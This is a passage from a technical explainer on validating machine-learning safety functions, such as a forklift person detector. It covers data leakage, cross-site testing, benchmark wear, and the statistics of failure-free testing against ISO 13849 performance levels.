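Each bearing also has a measurement that identifies it but has no connection with faults. When the same bearings appeared in training and test data, a method called logistic regression beat a small decision tree and scored above 90.3%, which it could do only by recognising individual bearings. On new bearings, the tree did better whenever the training data included at least four bearings.

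On unseen CWRU bearings, a random forest (a collection of decision trees) using engineer-designed measurements scored 85.1%, while the best neural network tested scored 74.5%. Vieira and colleagues suspect that neural networks are popular in this field partly because of leaky tests, since models with more capacity are better at memorising.

The problem persists in recent work. A review of 18 papers from 2025 found that eight split the data at random, nine split it by operating condition and one gave no details. All but one of the papers reported scores above 97%. The sample is small and only partly random, but an earlier review found that 40 of 41 papers using the CWRU data had designs open to the same kind of bias.

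### Leakage in other fields

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected reviews of published research and found leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. By May 2024, the running list in Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields, including medicine and mining. The list includes only fields where someone looked for errors and found them, so it can't show what share of all papers have errors.

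Kapoor and Narayanan sort leakage into eight types under three headings, all of which could affect the forklift:

- **No clean separation of training and test data.** The developers adjust every image using the average brightness of the whole collection, test images included. Making flipped or darkened copies before the split has a similar effect, since copies of one photograph can land on both sides.
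- **Inputs the model should not have.** The developers film the scenes with people using one camera and the empty aisles using another. The model learns to tell the cameras apart.
- **Test data from the wrong distribution.** The manufacturer wants to claim that the truck works in new warehouses but tests it only in the old ones. The bearing studies arguably belong here.

Kapoor and Narayanan also re-examined research on predicting civil wars, in which several papers had claimed that complex models beat logistic regression. After they corrected the leakage, the complex models were not substantially better. Nobody could have spotted the errors just by reading the papers. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* describes a cancer paper in *Nature* that was cited over 600 times before anyone found the leak. A forklift maker buying a detector from a supplier should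 therefore ask for the list of recordings in each set as well as the test report.

### Three ways to use several sources

The simplest way to test a model on unfamiliar data is to set aside an external data set until development ends. Other people film it at another site with their own equipment, and the developers run the finished model on it once. This tests the exact model that will go on the truck, but on data from only one other site, and a poor score can be hard to interpret. If the outside team labels workers who are visible only through a window and the developers' annotators do not, the score will count some disagreements about labels as misses.

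Leave-one-site-out testing gets more test scores from the same data. With images from five warehouses, the developers train on four and test on the fifth, then repeat this until they have tested on every warehouse. Each time, they have to choose the threshold and other settings using only the four training warehouses. This gives five scores on unfamiliar sites, but each comes from a different model. The manufacturer will probably sell a sixth model, trained on all the data, which nobody has tested on an unfamiliar site. The scores are evidence about the training method, and the final model still needs an external test.

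Choosing what to leave out can be difficult. Factories often record vibration by sensor and don't know which bearing was in place at the time. Vieira and colleagues suggest leaving out whole sensors in that case, but warn that a sensor can pick up vibration from a neighbouring bearing. Leaving out groups of neighbouring sensors is safer, and leaving out entire machines is safer still. The same problem arises with forklifts when cameras on two trucks film the same worker from opposite ends of an aisle.

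A table of training sources against test sources shows where a model performs poorly on data from a source it wasn't trained on. In this invented example, the developers train a separate model for each of three warehouses and test every model on all three. When they test a model on its own warehouse, they use recordings that weren't in its training data. The figures are miss rates.

| Trained in | Tested in A | Tested in B | Tested in C |
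|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3% | 12% | 25% |
| B | 9% | 4% | 22% |
| C | 8% | 10% | 5% |

A model tested only in its own warehouse would appear to miss 3% to 5% of people. The models from A and B do badly in C, but C's own model does well there, so the images from C are probably unusual rather than especially hard. If C's own model had also missed 25%, the engineers would first check whether the people in those images were visible and whether the labels were right. C's model also does better than the others in warehouses it was not trained on, which suggests that C's images contain something useful that the images from A and B lack.

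Knap, Jachymczyk and Lalik, in *Leakage-Safe, Reproducible Benchmarking for Vibration-Based Fault Diagnosis*, define six fixed source-to-target tests of this kind on the CWRU and Paderborn data. The tests change, among other things, the load, the measuring equipment, the origin of the damage or the bearing itself. Some were almost too easy and others much harder. The researchers keep each recording whole, but the test that changes the load uses the same CWRU bearings on both sides, which Vieira and colleagues would count as leakage. Both positions make sense for different claims. The load test can show whether a model works under a new load on a known bearing, but that claim has little practical use because a factory would normally replace a bearing once it knew of the damage.

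### Averages that hide a failing site

With scores from several sites, the manufacturer has to decide which figure counts. Here is another invented test, in five warehouses.

| Warehouse | Frames with a person | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,000 | 80 | 2% |
| B | 3,000 | 60 | 2% |
| C | 2,000 | 60 | 3% |
| D | 800 | 24 | 3% |
| E | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| **All frames together** | 10,000 | 284 | **2.8%** |
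| **Average of the five sites** | | | **8%** |
| **Worst site** | | | **30%** |

The overall miss rate of 2.8% is correct, but relying on it in warehouse E would be dangerous. E supplied only 2% of the frames, perhaps because it was the coldest place to film, so the overall figure hides its 30% miss rate. Counting each warehouse equally raises the figure to 8%, which should cause concern, but only the worst-site score shows the problem at E clearly.

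A site's score can hide poor results for a subgroup, such as people crouching in dim light, just as the average for the orchard images could hide poor results for people in unusual poses. Vieira and colleagues' best model for the Ottawa bearings, for example, averaged 93.1% over four types of fault on unseen bearings. It scored above 96.7% on three types but only 80.8% on faults in the cage, the part that holds the balls apart. With the threshold set to catch 90% of the faults, it raised false alarms on 46% of the examples without a cage fault. For the other types, the figure was under 10%.

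Worst-case scores can mislead because small subgroups can score badly by chance. For example, suppose a model that misses exactly 5% of people in every condition is tested on 20 subgroups of 20 independent images each. Each subgroup has about a 7.5% chance of showing three or more misses, a miss rate of at least 15%. The chance that at least one of the 20 subgroups will do so is about 79%. When a subgroup's miss rate is alarming, the engineers should therefore collect more images of that condition and recalculate the rate from the new images alone.

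It helps to fix the sites, the subgroups and the acceptable miss rate for each before running the test. Otherwise, testers may be tempted to merge warehouse E with warehouse A to get a lower combined miss rate of 3.3%. Even if they report the sites separately, a sixth warehouse could have a higher miss rate than the worst of the five. How much five sites can show about a sixth depends on the statistics of small samples.

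### Robot arms in rearranged scenes

Tests of robot-control models show the effect of changing one condition at a time. A vision-language-action model uses camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bottle in the basket", to control a robot arm. Researchers usually compare these models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks. According to *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey of the field, most scores are now between about 97% and 99%.

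Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test tasks in LIBERO are nearly the same as the training tasks. The instruction, objects, surroundings and goal stay the same, and only the objects' starting positions change, by amounts too small to see. When the researchers moved the objects further, the success rates of OpenVLA and π0, two widely used models, fell from above 90% to zero. A newer model, π0.5, still succeeded 38% of the time on one group of tasks. When the researchers removed the bottle that the arm was supposed to pick up, the arm still made the grasping motion where the bottle would normally have been. A real arm with this fault would reach into a space where somebody's hand might be.

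*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models under seven kinds of change: camera view, the arm's starting pose, lighting, background, image noise, wording of the instruction and layout of the objects. The table shows four of the models, which failed in different ways. Its last column is a simple average over all seven changes, calculated from the published scores.

| Model | No change | Camera view | Starting pose | Lighting | Layout | Average of seven changes |
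|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 85.8% | 77.1% | 72.9% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 50.3% | 59.1% | 34.3% | 46.4% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 79.6% | 70.4% | 55.9% |
| π0-fast | 85.5% | 66.4% | 24.8% | 73.0% | 70.3% | 63.0% |

The paper's headline result is a fall in success rate from 95% to below 30%. That matches the results for π0 and UniVLA with a new camera view, but OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 60% of those trials, partly because it also has a camera on the arm's wrist and the test moved only the fixed camera. A version without the wrist camera succeeded in 16.8%. That result could be useful to a factory where people might knock the camera mount.

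A stable score can be misleading too. Rewording the instructions lowered success rates relatively little. Fei and colleagues then gave OpenVLA-OFT no instruction, and it did about as well as before on one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to go for the original object. The new wording had made little difference largely because the model ignored it. Engineers can run the same check on any model by removing an input that should matter and seeing whether the score drops.

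π0 succeeded in 70.4% of Fei and colleagues' trials with a new layout but in none of Zhou and colleagues' trials with new positions. These results are not directly comparable, because some of the new layouts only added distracting objects, which did π0 little harm. When Fei and colleagues moved the target itself, π0's success rate dropped much more. The distance also matters. Zhou and colleagues found that π0's performance collapsed once the object was more than 0.2 simulator units from its usual place, while π0.5's held up until about 0.4. A buyer therefore needs to know what was moved and how far, which a test report that mentions only "changed layout" leaves out.

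Newer models do much better. *LIBERO-Plus* has become a standard test, and *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) ranks π0.5 first of 14 models at 84.6%. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% for its own model, which scores 98.2% without changes, but acknowledges that the method does not solve the problem of new viewpoints or large rearrangements. These scores are averages, and results still vary widely with the type of change. The model in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) succeeds in 98.3% of trials with new lighting but 66.0% with a new starting pose. These are the developers' own results, and all come from simulation.

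### Does a good score on familiar data predict anything?

A model's score on familiar scenes gives some indication of how well it will do on changed ones. Fei and colleagues' ten models rank similarly by their ordinary LIBERO score and by their average under the seven changes. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, is 0.82. The top three models are the same in both rankings, and so are the bottom two. A forklift maker with 30 candidate models could reasonably use a cheap test on familiar data to discard the worst 20. However, ten models is a small sample, and four of them are versions of OpenVLA, so the true relationship could be a good deal weaker.

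The exceptions matter more when choosing among the models that remain. π0-fast ranks eighth on the familiar scenes but fourth on the changed ones, and it has the best score when the camera moves. UniVLA and the version of OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera differ by 0.1 points on the familiar scenes, but with a new layout they score 34.3% and 72.3% respectively. The correlation also depends on the kind of change, and it drops to 0.49 when only the starting pose is new.

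The size of the drop is even harder to predict than the ranking. OpenVLA-OFT loses 24 points on average and UniVLA loses 49, though they started two points apart. A manufacturer therefore can't estimate the miss rate in new warehouses by adding a standard allowance to a 3% miss rate in familiar ones.

Leakage, or a test that has become too easy, can remove what predictive value test scores have. In the artificial bearing data, leakage reversed the order of the two methods. On the real Ottawa recordings, three ways of preparing the signal differed by about three points on unseen bearings but by almost nothing on later parts of the training recordings. When all the leading models score between 97% and 99% on LIBERO, the differences between them may be little more than noise. *Vision-Language-Action Models* notes that some models reach these scores without any earlier training on robot data,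 so LIBERO can no longer show what such training adds.

Grachev, LaRocque and Moured (2026) show in *How Much of Your VLA is kNN* how little a model needs to learn to do well on LIBERO. They trained no control policy. Their program finds moments in the training demonstrations that resemble the current scene and repeats the movements recorded there, and it succeeds in 91.7% of the tasks. Its performance also dropped less under the *LIBERO-Plus* changes than that of any other method they tested. Copying can evidently work despite quite a lot of variation, so a small drop in performance is weak evidence that a model has understood its task.

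### When five sources are really two

Five data sets may have a lot in common, in which case the test results from them are not five independent pieces of evidence. If all five were recorded with the same model of camera, testing on them doesn't show how well the detector performs with a different lens. If the annotators of all five left out anyone who was more than half hidden, the detector could miss such people in every data set without lowering its score. Data sets from the web may contain the same photographs, and they share a bias towards pictures that somebody thought worth uploading, which seldom include blurred photographs of a worker's back behind a pallet.

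*LIBERO-PRO* and *LIBERO-Plus* come from separate teams, but both start from the LIBERO tasks, so they would share any mistake in how LIBERO simulates a gripper. A few hundred trials on a real arm would add a kind of evidence that a third variation on LIBERO could not.

The same thing happens within a single collection. Vieira and colleagues' version of the CWRU data contains 144 recordings from only 20 bearings, and half of the recordings come from the two healthy bearings. One of the Ottawa test sets contains up to 240 one-second segments from only 24 recordings, and segments from the same recording get very similar scores. Repeating the split doesn't add new bearings. When Vieira and colleagues split the 17 Paderborn bearings in 100 different ways, their best model's scores averaged 79.6%, with a standard deviation of 13 points. A laboratory that had tried only one split could easily have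 reported 67% or 93%.

Variety also helps training. In the Ottawa experiments, the researchers kept the number of training samples the model processed about the same and changed only how many bearings the samples came from. The model did better with more bearings. Ten minutes of film from each of 20 warehouses is therefore probably better training data than 200 minutes from one.

Engineers can check how many distinct sources they have by listing each data set's site, camera model, annotation team, labelling rules and origin in a table. If a column has the same entry in every row, the tests cannot vary that factor. For example, the data sets for a forklift sold across Europe might well all come from one country.

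### How a test set wears out

A test set also becomes less reliable as developers reuse it to choose between versions of a model. Suppose they have 20 versions of the detector, each with a true miss rate of 5%, and test them all on the same 1,000 independent images of people. The measured miss rates will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. If the versions make their mistakes independently, the best of the 20 will typically score about 3.7%. Developers who pick that version and report its score will understate its miss rate, which is still 5%. In practice, versions of one model tend to miss the same people, which makes the effect smaller, but developers may also try several hundred versions, which makes it larger.

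Developers can fit a model to the test images without training on them. Each time they keep a change because the test score improved, they fit the model a little more closely to those 1,000 images. Studying the failures speeds this up, which is why AMLAS withholds its verification data from the developers.

Public benchmarks become less reliable in the same way, as thousands of people use the scores to decide what to keep in their models. Mohseni and colleagues cite research showing that the fixed ImageNet test set is too limited to judge how well the best image classifiers handle real-world variety. *LIBERO-Plus* may also become less reliable, now that researchers design models with its seven changes in mind. Its scores rose in 2026, which could reflect sturdier models, closer fitting to the benchmark or both. Only tests with changes that the developers did not anticipate could distinguish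 between these explanations.

A final test set becomes less reliable as developers learn from its results. A manufacturer can slow this by keeping the set away from the developers, recording every use and reporting only whether the model passed, which reveals less than a score to one decimal place. When a model fails, the engineers have to look at the images to find out why. Those images then belong with the development data, and someone has to film another warehouse to replace them.

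## How many tests a safety claim needs

A good detector may make no mistakes during a test. That result still puts an upper limit on its true miss rate, and the limit falls as the number of tests grows. For the forklift, a sensible unit of testing is the encounter, which begins when somebody comes within 8 metres of the reversing truck and ends when they leave or the truck stops. An encounter counts as a miss unless the model detects the person in at least three of five frames, early enough for the truck to stop.

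### What 3,000 clean encounters show

Suppose each encounter has the same probability *p* of a miss, whatever happened in the others. The chance of getting through *n* encounters without a miss is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If that chance is 5% or less, a clean run would be a surprise from a model with a miss rate of *p*, and the testers can claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is lower. They therefore need:

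- (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05
- n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)
- n ≈ 3 ÷ p, because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small

A claim that the model misses fewer than 1 person in 1,000 takes 2,995 clean encounters, or about 3,000.

The 95% confidence level means that a model that misses exactly 1 person in 1,000 would pass the test by luck about one time in twenty. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that this particular model is good enough. That chance also depends on how likely the model was to be good before the test. *Driving to Safety*, by Kalra and Paddock, applies the same formula to self-driving cars and notes that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for components. At that level, the forklift test would need only 693 encounters, but a model that misses exactly 1 person in 1,000 would pass half the time.

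Tests on people in general provide little evidence about people who crouch. If one person in 50 is crouching, 3,000 encounters include about 60 with crouching workers. If the model detects all 60, the testers can only conclude that its miss rate for crouching workers is below about 5%. To claim a miss rate below 1 in 1,000, they need 3,000 encounters with crouching workers, and another 3,000 with workers lying down. Separate claims for all five postures in the test plan require 15,000 encounters. Even then, a model that misses 1 in 1,000 workers in every posture has a 23% chance of passing at least one of the five tests by luck. Testing each posture at 99% confidence reduces that chance to 5% but raises the total to about 23,000 encounters.

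### What one miss costs

If the model misses one person in the 3,000 encounters, the bound rises to about 1 in 630 and the test no longer supports the claim of 1 in 1,000. The testers could instead have planned a longer test that allows one or two misses. The table shows how many encounters each plan needs to support the claim, and how often each of two models that do meet it would pass.

| Misses allowed | Encounters needed | Model that misses 1 in 3,000 passes | Model that misses 1 in 10,000 passes |
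|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 37% | 74% |
| 1 | 4,700 | 53% | 92% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 65% | 97% |

A model with a third of the miss rate that the claim allows will still fail the zero-miss test more often than not. A manufacturer that expects its model to be only slightly better than the claim should therefore plan to test it on far more than 3,000 encounters.

The testers have to choose the plan in advance. If they aim for zero misses, see one, and then extend the run to 4,700 tests hoping for no more, a model whose miss rate is exactly at the limit has a 7.6% chance overall of passing. Each further extension raises that chance.

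Engineers will usually want to fix the model after a miss, but doing so resets the count of tests without a miss. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that a bad fix can make software worse by any amount, and that the only apparent way to gain confidence in a fix is a long run without failures. Programmers can see which lines they changed in ordinary software, but retraining can alter any part of a learned model. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, therefore conclude that engineers must revalidate the whole system each time they retrain the model.

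### From encounters to hours

Machine builders usually state the reliability of a safety function per hour. The conversion is simple:

dangerous failures per hour = encounters per hour × misses per encounter

Suppose somebody comes up behind the truck four times an hour. After 3,000 encounters without a failure, the manufacturer can claim fewer than 4 × 0.001 = 0.004 dangerous failures an hour, or one in 250 hours. At that limit, a truck used 2,000 hours a year could fail dangerously up to eight times a year.

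ISO 13849-1, the main international standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, sorts safety functions into five performance levels. Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)* lists the permitted rates. The last three columns of the table below follow from those rates, assuming four encounters an hour and 95% confidence.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Miss rate must be below | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 100 machines running continuously |
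|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 in 40,000 | 30,000 | 12.5 days |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 400,000 | 300,000 | 4 months |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 in 1.3 million | 1 million | 1.1 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 in 4 million | 3 million | 3.4 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1 in 40 million | 30 million | 34 years |

Even level a requires 40 times as many encounters as the 3,000 tested. Level d requires a rate just under one dangerous failure per million hours. Demonstrating that takes about three million hours, or 12 million encounters, without a failure. A hundred trucks, each working 2,000 hours a year, would need 15 years to accumulate those hours. At one failure per million hours, a fleet of 10,000 such trucks would still have about 20 dangerous failures a year.

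IFA (2017), the safety institute of Germany's accident insurers, explains in its guide to the standard that designers choose the required level by asking how bad the injury would be, how often people are in danger and whether they could avoid the accident. The required level therefore already allows for the chance that people will jump out of the way, and allowing for it again when measuring the failure rate would count it twice.

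The dangerous failure rate also depends on the number of encounters per hour. In a warehouse with 40 an hour, the same model fails dangerously ten times as often, which would drop it from level d to level c or b. The 2023 edition of the standard requires designers to specify how often a safety function will have to act, according to DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023).

Morikawa and Matsubara propose using the same conversion for learned models. They borrow it from IEC TS 62998-1, a specification for sensors that protect people:

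P > 1 − L ÷ D

Here *P* is the probability of a safe output, *L* the highest permitted rate of dangerous failures per hour, and *D* the number of demands per hour. With *L* at one in a million and *D* at four, *P* must exceed 1 − 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, so the chance of an unsafe output must be below 1 in 4 million, as for the forklift. In their example, a model estimates distances and its errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). Engineers could then calculate the chance of a dangerous error from a few thousand measurements. But dangerous errors would be more than five standard deviations from the average, and a few thousand measurements can't show whether the curve still fits that far out. It would not fit if the model occasionally failed to detect a person at all.

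### How machine builders normally reach level d

Designers calculate the failure rate of an emergency stop button rather than run 100 machines for three years to prove that it works. According to IFA, they base the calculation on the expected life of the components, the arrangement of the circuits, the share of faults that self-tests catch, and the precautions against one cause disabling two channels at once. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2026) adds more precise formulas for systems with one or two channels. These formulas use Markov models, which track the probability that a system is in each of its working or failed states.

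These calculations work because relays and valves wear out at rates that manufacturers can measure on large numbers of identical parts. A model that misses crouching workers has had that fault since it left the factory, and every copy has it too. IFA treats faults of this kind, including software faults, separately from random hardware failures, and designers control them by following development rules that get stricter with the level. A forklift maker could therefore calculate a low hourly failure rate for the camera, processor and brake circuit without counting any of the people the model misses.

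The development rules don't close the gap, since DGUV notes that the software section of the 2023 edition has no specific requirements for artificial intelligence. Measuring the model's misses and adding them to the hardware failure rate might close it, but *AI at work* (Becker, Junginger and colleagues, 2021) calls the idea of probabilistic acceptance criteria for such functions "as promising as it is controversial". The approach is difficult partly because misses are much harder to count than they seem.

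### Why frames are not tests

At ten frames a second, a camera takes 3,000 frames in five minutes. Those frames are not independent tests, so the forklift maker cannot finish testing in that time.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, give a formula for converting failures per input into failures over time. For *K* inputs an hour, each with the same probability *p* of failure, the chance of at least one failure in *t* hours is:

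1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − e^(−Kpt)

For the forklift, *K* is 36,000, so level d would allow about one failure in 36 billion frames. This is the wrong target for a camera, because not every missed frame is a dangerous failure, and the dangerous misses come in clusters within a single encounter rather than evenly over time.

A common approximation shows how much clustering reduces the value of the data. If the data come in groups of *m*, and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group, *n* results are worth about as much as this many independent ones:

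effective number = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

A test set of 3,000 frames from 100 encounters, 30 from each, is worth about 124 independent tests if the correlation between frames in an encounter is 0.8. If the model always gets either all or none of an encounter's frames right, the set is worth 100 tests. A result with no misses then supports a claim that the miss rate is below about 3%, instead of the 1 in 1,000 that 3,000 independent tests would support.

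Encounters also form groups, because those in the same warehouse share the lighting, the floor and the colour of the jackets. If testers stage 300 encounters in each of ten warehouses, and the correlation within a warehouse is only 0.05, the 3,000 encounters give only as much information as about 188 independent ones. Staging ten times as many in the same warehouses raises this number to 199, and more encounters there can never raise it above 200. Spreading about 3,000 encounters over 59 warehouses raises it to roughly 860 with the same amount of filming, but requires much more driving.

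### How many warehouses?

The formula for encounters also works for sites. Suppose the manufacturer picks warehouses at random from all those where it expects to sell the truck, and the model passes in every one. The share of warehouses where it would fail could still be as high as this, at 95% confidence:

| Warehouses tested, all passed | Share that could still fail |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
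| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Good results at five sites are therefore very weak evidence of how the truck will work at a sixth. Even after good results at ten sites, more than a quarter of customers could still get a truck that doesn't work properly in their building.

Littlewood and Strigini made a similar point earlier about ordinary software. They described reliability as a property of a program in a particular environment, and noted that an operating system's reliability differs greatly from one site to another. They saw no way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another. The bearing models that scored perfectly on familiar bearings and poorly on new ones suggest that the problem remains.

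A short test is usually enough to identify a very bad site. If the model misses 30% of encounters at a site, it has less than a 3% chance of completing ten without a miss. If one warehouse in ten is that bad, a test in ten random warehouses has a 35% chance of including none of them, however many encounters the testers film at each. Testing ten encounters in each of 59 random warehouses leaves only about a 0.2% chance of failing to detect the problem, and takes about a fifth as many encounters as the 3,000-encounter test. But ten encounters can't reliably distinguish a site with a 1% miss rate from one with none, so a manufacturer that wants to claim low miss rates at each site needs to test many sites, with many encounters at each.

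Choosing test sites at random is also difficult in practice. A manufacturer tends to test at nearby sites with friendly managers, and a customer who lets engineers film for a week may well keep a tidier warehouse than one who refuses. The figures in the table don't apply to sites chosen this way. Drawing names at random from the customer list would help, although it would leave out future customers.

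### The case that testing cannot prove very low rates

Aviation engineers met these limits decades ago. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, consider a flight-control system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. It would fail on average once in about ten billion hours, so testers would expect to run one copy for over a million years, or 10,000 copies for 114 years, to see a single failure, which would be too few to estimate the failure rate well.

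Butler and Finelli then consider whether testers could avoid this problem by finding faults, fixing them and extrapolating from the improvement. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. Butler and Finelli fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these figures and extended it. By this projection, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years. Even this estimate assumes that the line stays straight far beyond the data.

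Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the faults that cause frequent failures show up early, leaving those that cause failures increasingly rarely. In tests of a command and control system, after 40 failures the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. The equivalent in a warehouse might be a worker in a mascot costume, who would not appear in any reasonable amount of ordinary filming.

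Their best-known result concerns a system that has never failed. If the observers start with no opinion about its reliability, and it then runs for *t₀* hours without failing:

chance of no failure in the next t hours = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

When *t* equals *t₀*, the probability is one half, so after three million hours without a failure, the forklift would have only an even chance of running another three million without one. A failure-free record can support a prediction about a similar length of time, but not about one a thousand times longer.

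Kalra and Paddock apply the argument to self-driving cars. Americans had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a manufacturer would need 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Estimating the cars' death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock find that a few million miles could be enough for injuries and reported crashes, which are much more common, if the cars had none in that distance.

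All three papers are right about the rates they discuss, but level d allows a failure rate a thousand times higher than one in a billion hours. Level d would count as moderate reliability on Butler and Finelli's scale. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Ashmore adds that following a standard without quantifying reliability may miss chances to reduce risk. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, recommends statistical testing most strongly at its highest safety level, while recognising that such testing can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

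Butler and Finelli also allow an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but that engineers can test quickly. The forklift seems to qualify, because it meets a person only every 15 minutes, whereas a test track could send a dummy behind it every 30 seconds. A hundred trucks would get through 12 million encounters in about six weeks. However, these would be a few hundred scenes, each repeated tens of thousands of times, so the effective number of tests would be closer to a few hundred. Simulation can supply more variety, but then the safety claim also depends on how realistic the simulation is.

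Trucks already in customers' hands could supply the hours instead. Ten thousand of them working 2,000 hours a year would reach three million in under two months. Morikawa and Matsubara list conditions for using such a record as evidence, including an identical program on an identical chip and a long history, for example a year or more under IEC 61508. They note that these conditions rule out retraining the model. Drivers also have to notice and report the misses. If they report only half, a record with no reported misses needs twice as many hours to support the same claim. They may report fewer than half, because usually nothing happens to alert them to a miss.

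### What earlier evidence can save

The calculations so far ignore whatever the engineers knew before the test. Bayesian statistics lets them include it. They begin with a prior, which states how likely they consider each possible failure rate, and the test results turn it into a posterior. In the simplest version of Littlewood and Strigini's model, a single number *b* describes the prior, and it works like *b* hours of failure-free running that the engineers already have:

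chance of no failure in the next t hours = (b + t₀) ÷ (b + t₀ + t)

An assessor whose prior is worth two million hours therefore needs only one million more to reach 95% confidence in level d, but choosing that prior means being 86% sure of level d before the test begins. Littlewood and Strigini give a starker example, in which the goal is an even chance of surviving a million hours and the testers are willing to run only a thousand. They find that the testers essentially have to believe from the start that the system meets the goal.

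Such a strong belief needs its own evidence. The manufacturer might point to ten earlier products that all met their targets. If the assessor started with no opinion about the company's methods, the chance that the next product also succeeds after n successes is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2), or 11 in 12 after ten. There is still a one-in-twelve chance of failure, even if the eleventh product is like the other ten. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two programs are. A forklift detector with new training data and a different camera is probably not very similar to last year's model, even if it has the same name.

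Combining a company's good record with a test that shows no failures gives more confidence than either alone, but Littlewood and Strigini judge that it does not give dramatically more. The calculations for learned models give no reason to expect a larger gain.

### Assuming the worst about a prior

Priors also pose a less obvious problem. An assessor may have good reasons to be 80% sure that the failure rate is below some figure, but the calculation requires a probability curve over every possible rate. Most people pick a convenient curve, and its shape can affect the answer even though no evidence supports it.

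Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this by asking the assessor for only one or two beliefs. It then considers every prior that fits those beliefs and uses whichever gives the least confidence in the system. Suppose the assessor has confidence θ that the forklift's failure rate is no higher than a design goal *g* of 10⁻⁷ an hour, and wants to know whether it meets the requirement *r* of 10⁻⁶. The worst prior puts all of θ exactly at *g*, because of all the acceptable rates up to *g* this one makes a clean run least likely. It puts the remaining probability just above *r*, because of all the unacceptable rates this one is hardest to tell from a good one. After *t* failure-free hours:

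confidence that the rate is at most r = θe^(−gt) ÷ (θe^(−gt) + (1 − θ)e^(−rt))

Solving for 95% confidence gives the amount of testing still needed:

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 10⁻⁷ | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 100 machines running continuously |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.8 million | 5.5 years |
| 50% | 3.3 million | 3.7 years |
| 80% | 1.7 million | 2.0 years |
| 90% | 0.8 million | 11 months |
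| 95% | none | none |

A weak prior makes the test longer than the three million hours needed without one. The ordinary test limits how often a bad system would pass, whereas the Bayesian calculation gives the assessor's confidence in this system, which should be lower if the assessor started with doubts. At the other end of the table, an assessor who is already 95% sure needs no test, so a manufacturer has an incentive to find a confident assessor.

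The method protects against errors in the prior's shape but not in the probability the assessor assigns. If the assessor wrote 80% when the right figure was 50%, testing of the truck would stop after 1.7 million hours with 83% confidence instead of 95%. The method also assumes that the test hours resemble real use, so hours from ten tidy warehouses are evidence only about similar warehouses.

A single failure reduces confidence to zero, because the worst prior now puts all the favorable probability on a failure rate of zero, which the failure has ruled out. To get a useful answer, the assessor has to add another belief, such as the lowest failure rate that any detector of this kind could plausibly achieve. That seems reasonable for a warehouse camera, which nobody should expect to be perfect.

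An assessor's confidence before testing should depend partly on how often such assessments turn out to be right. *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025), a talk on work with Peter Bishop and Andrey Povyakalo, starts from the observation that expensive analyses supporting very low accident probabilities are "so often wrong", without anybody having to be dishonest. Suppose the forklift maker's analysis gives a rate of 10⁻⁷ an hour, but there is a 5% chance that it rests on a mistake and the true rate is 10⁻⁴. The expected rate is then 0.95 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.05 × 10⁻⁴, or about 5 × 10⁻⁶, which is five times the limit for level d. Nearly all of it comes from the 5% chance of a mistake. Improving the analysis from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ would barely change the total, whereas finding the mistake, or showing that there isn't one, could reduce it by a factor of 50.

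## What people do before release

The forklift maker's analysis could be wrong because nobody labelled a worker in the test images, or because an engineer explained away a failure too quickly. People can catch such mistakes before release if they have the right information and the power to stop the work. The table shows one reasonable way to divide the tasks.

| Task | Who does it | What they see | What they can stop | What record they leave |
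|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling | Trained annotators | Frames and written rules, but not the model's output | A batch for which the rules are unclear | Each annotator's original labels |
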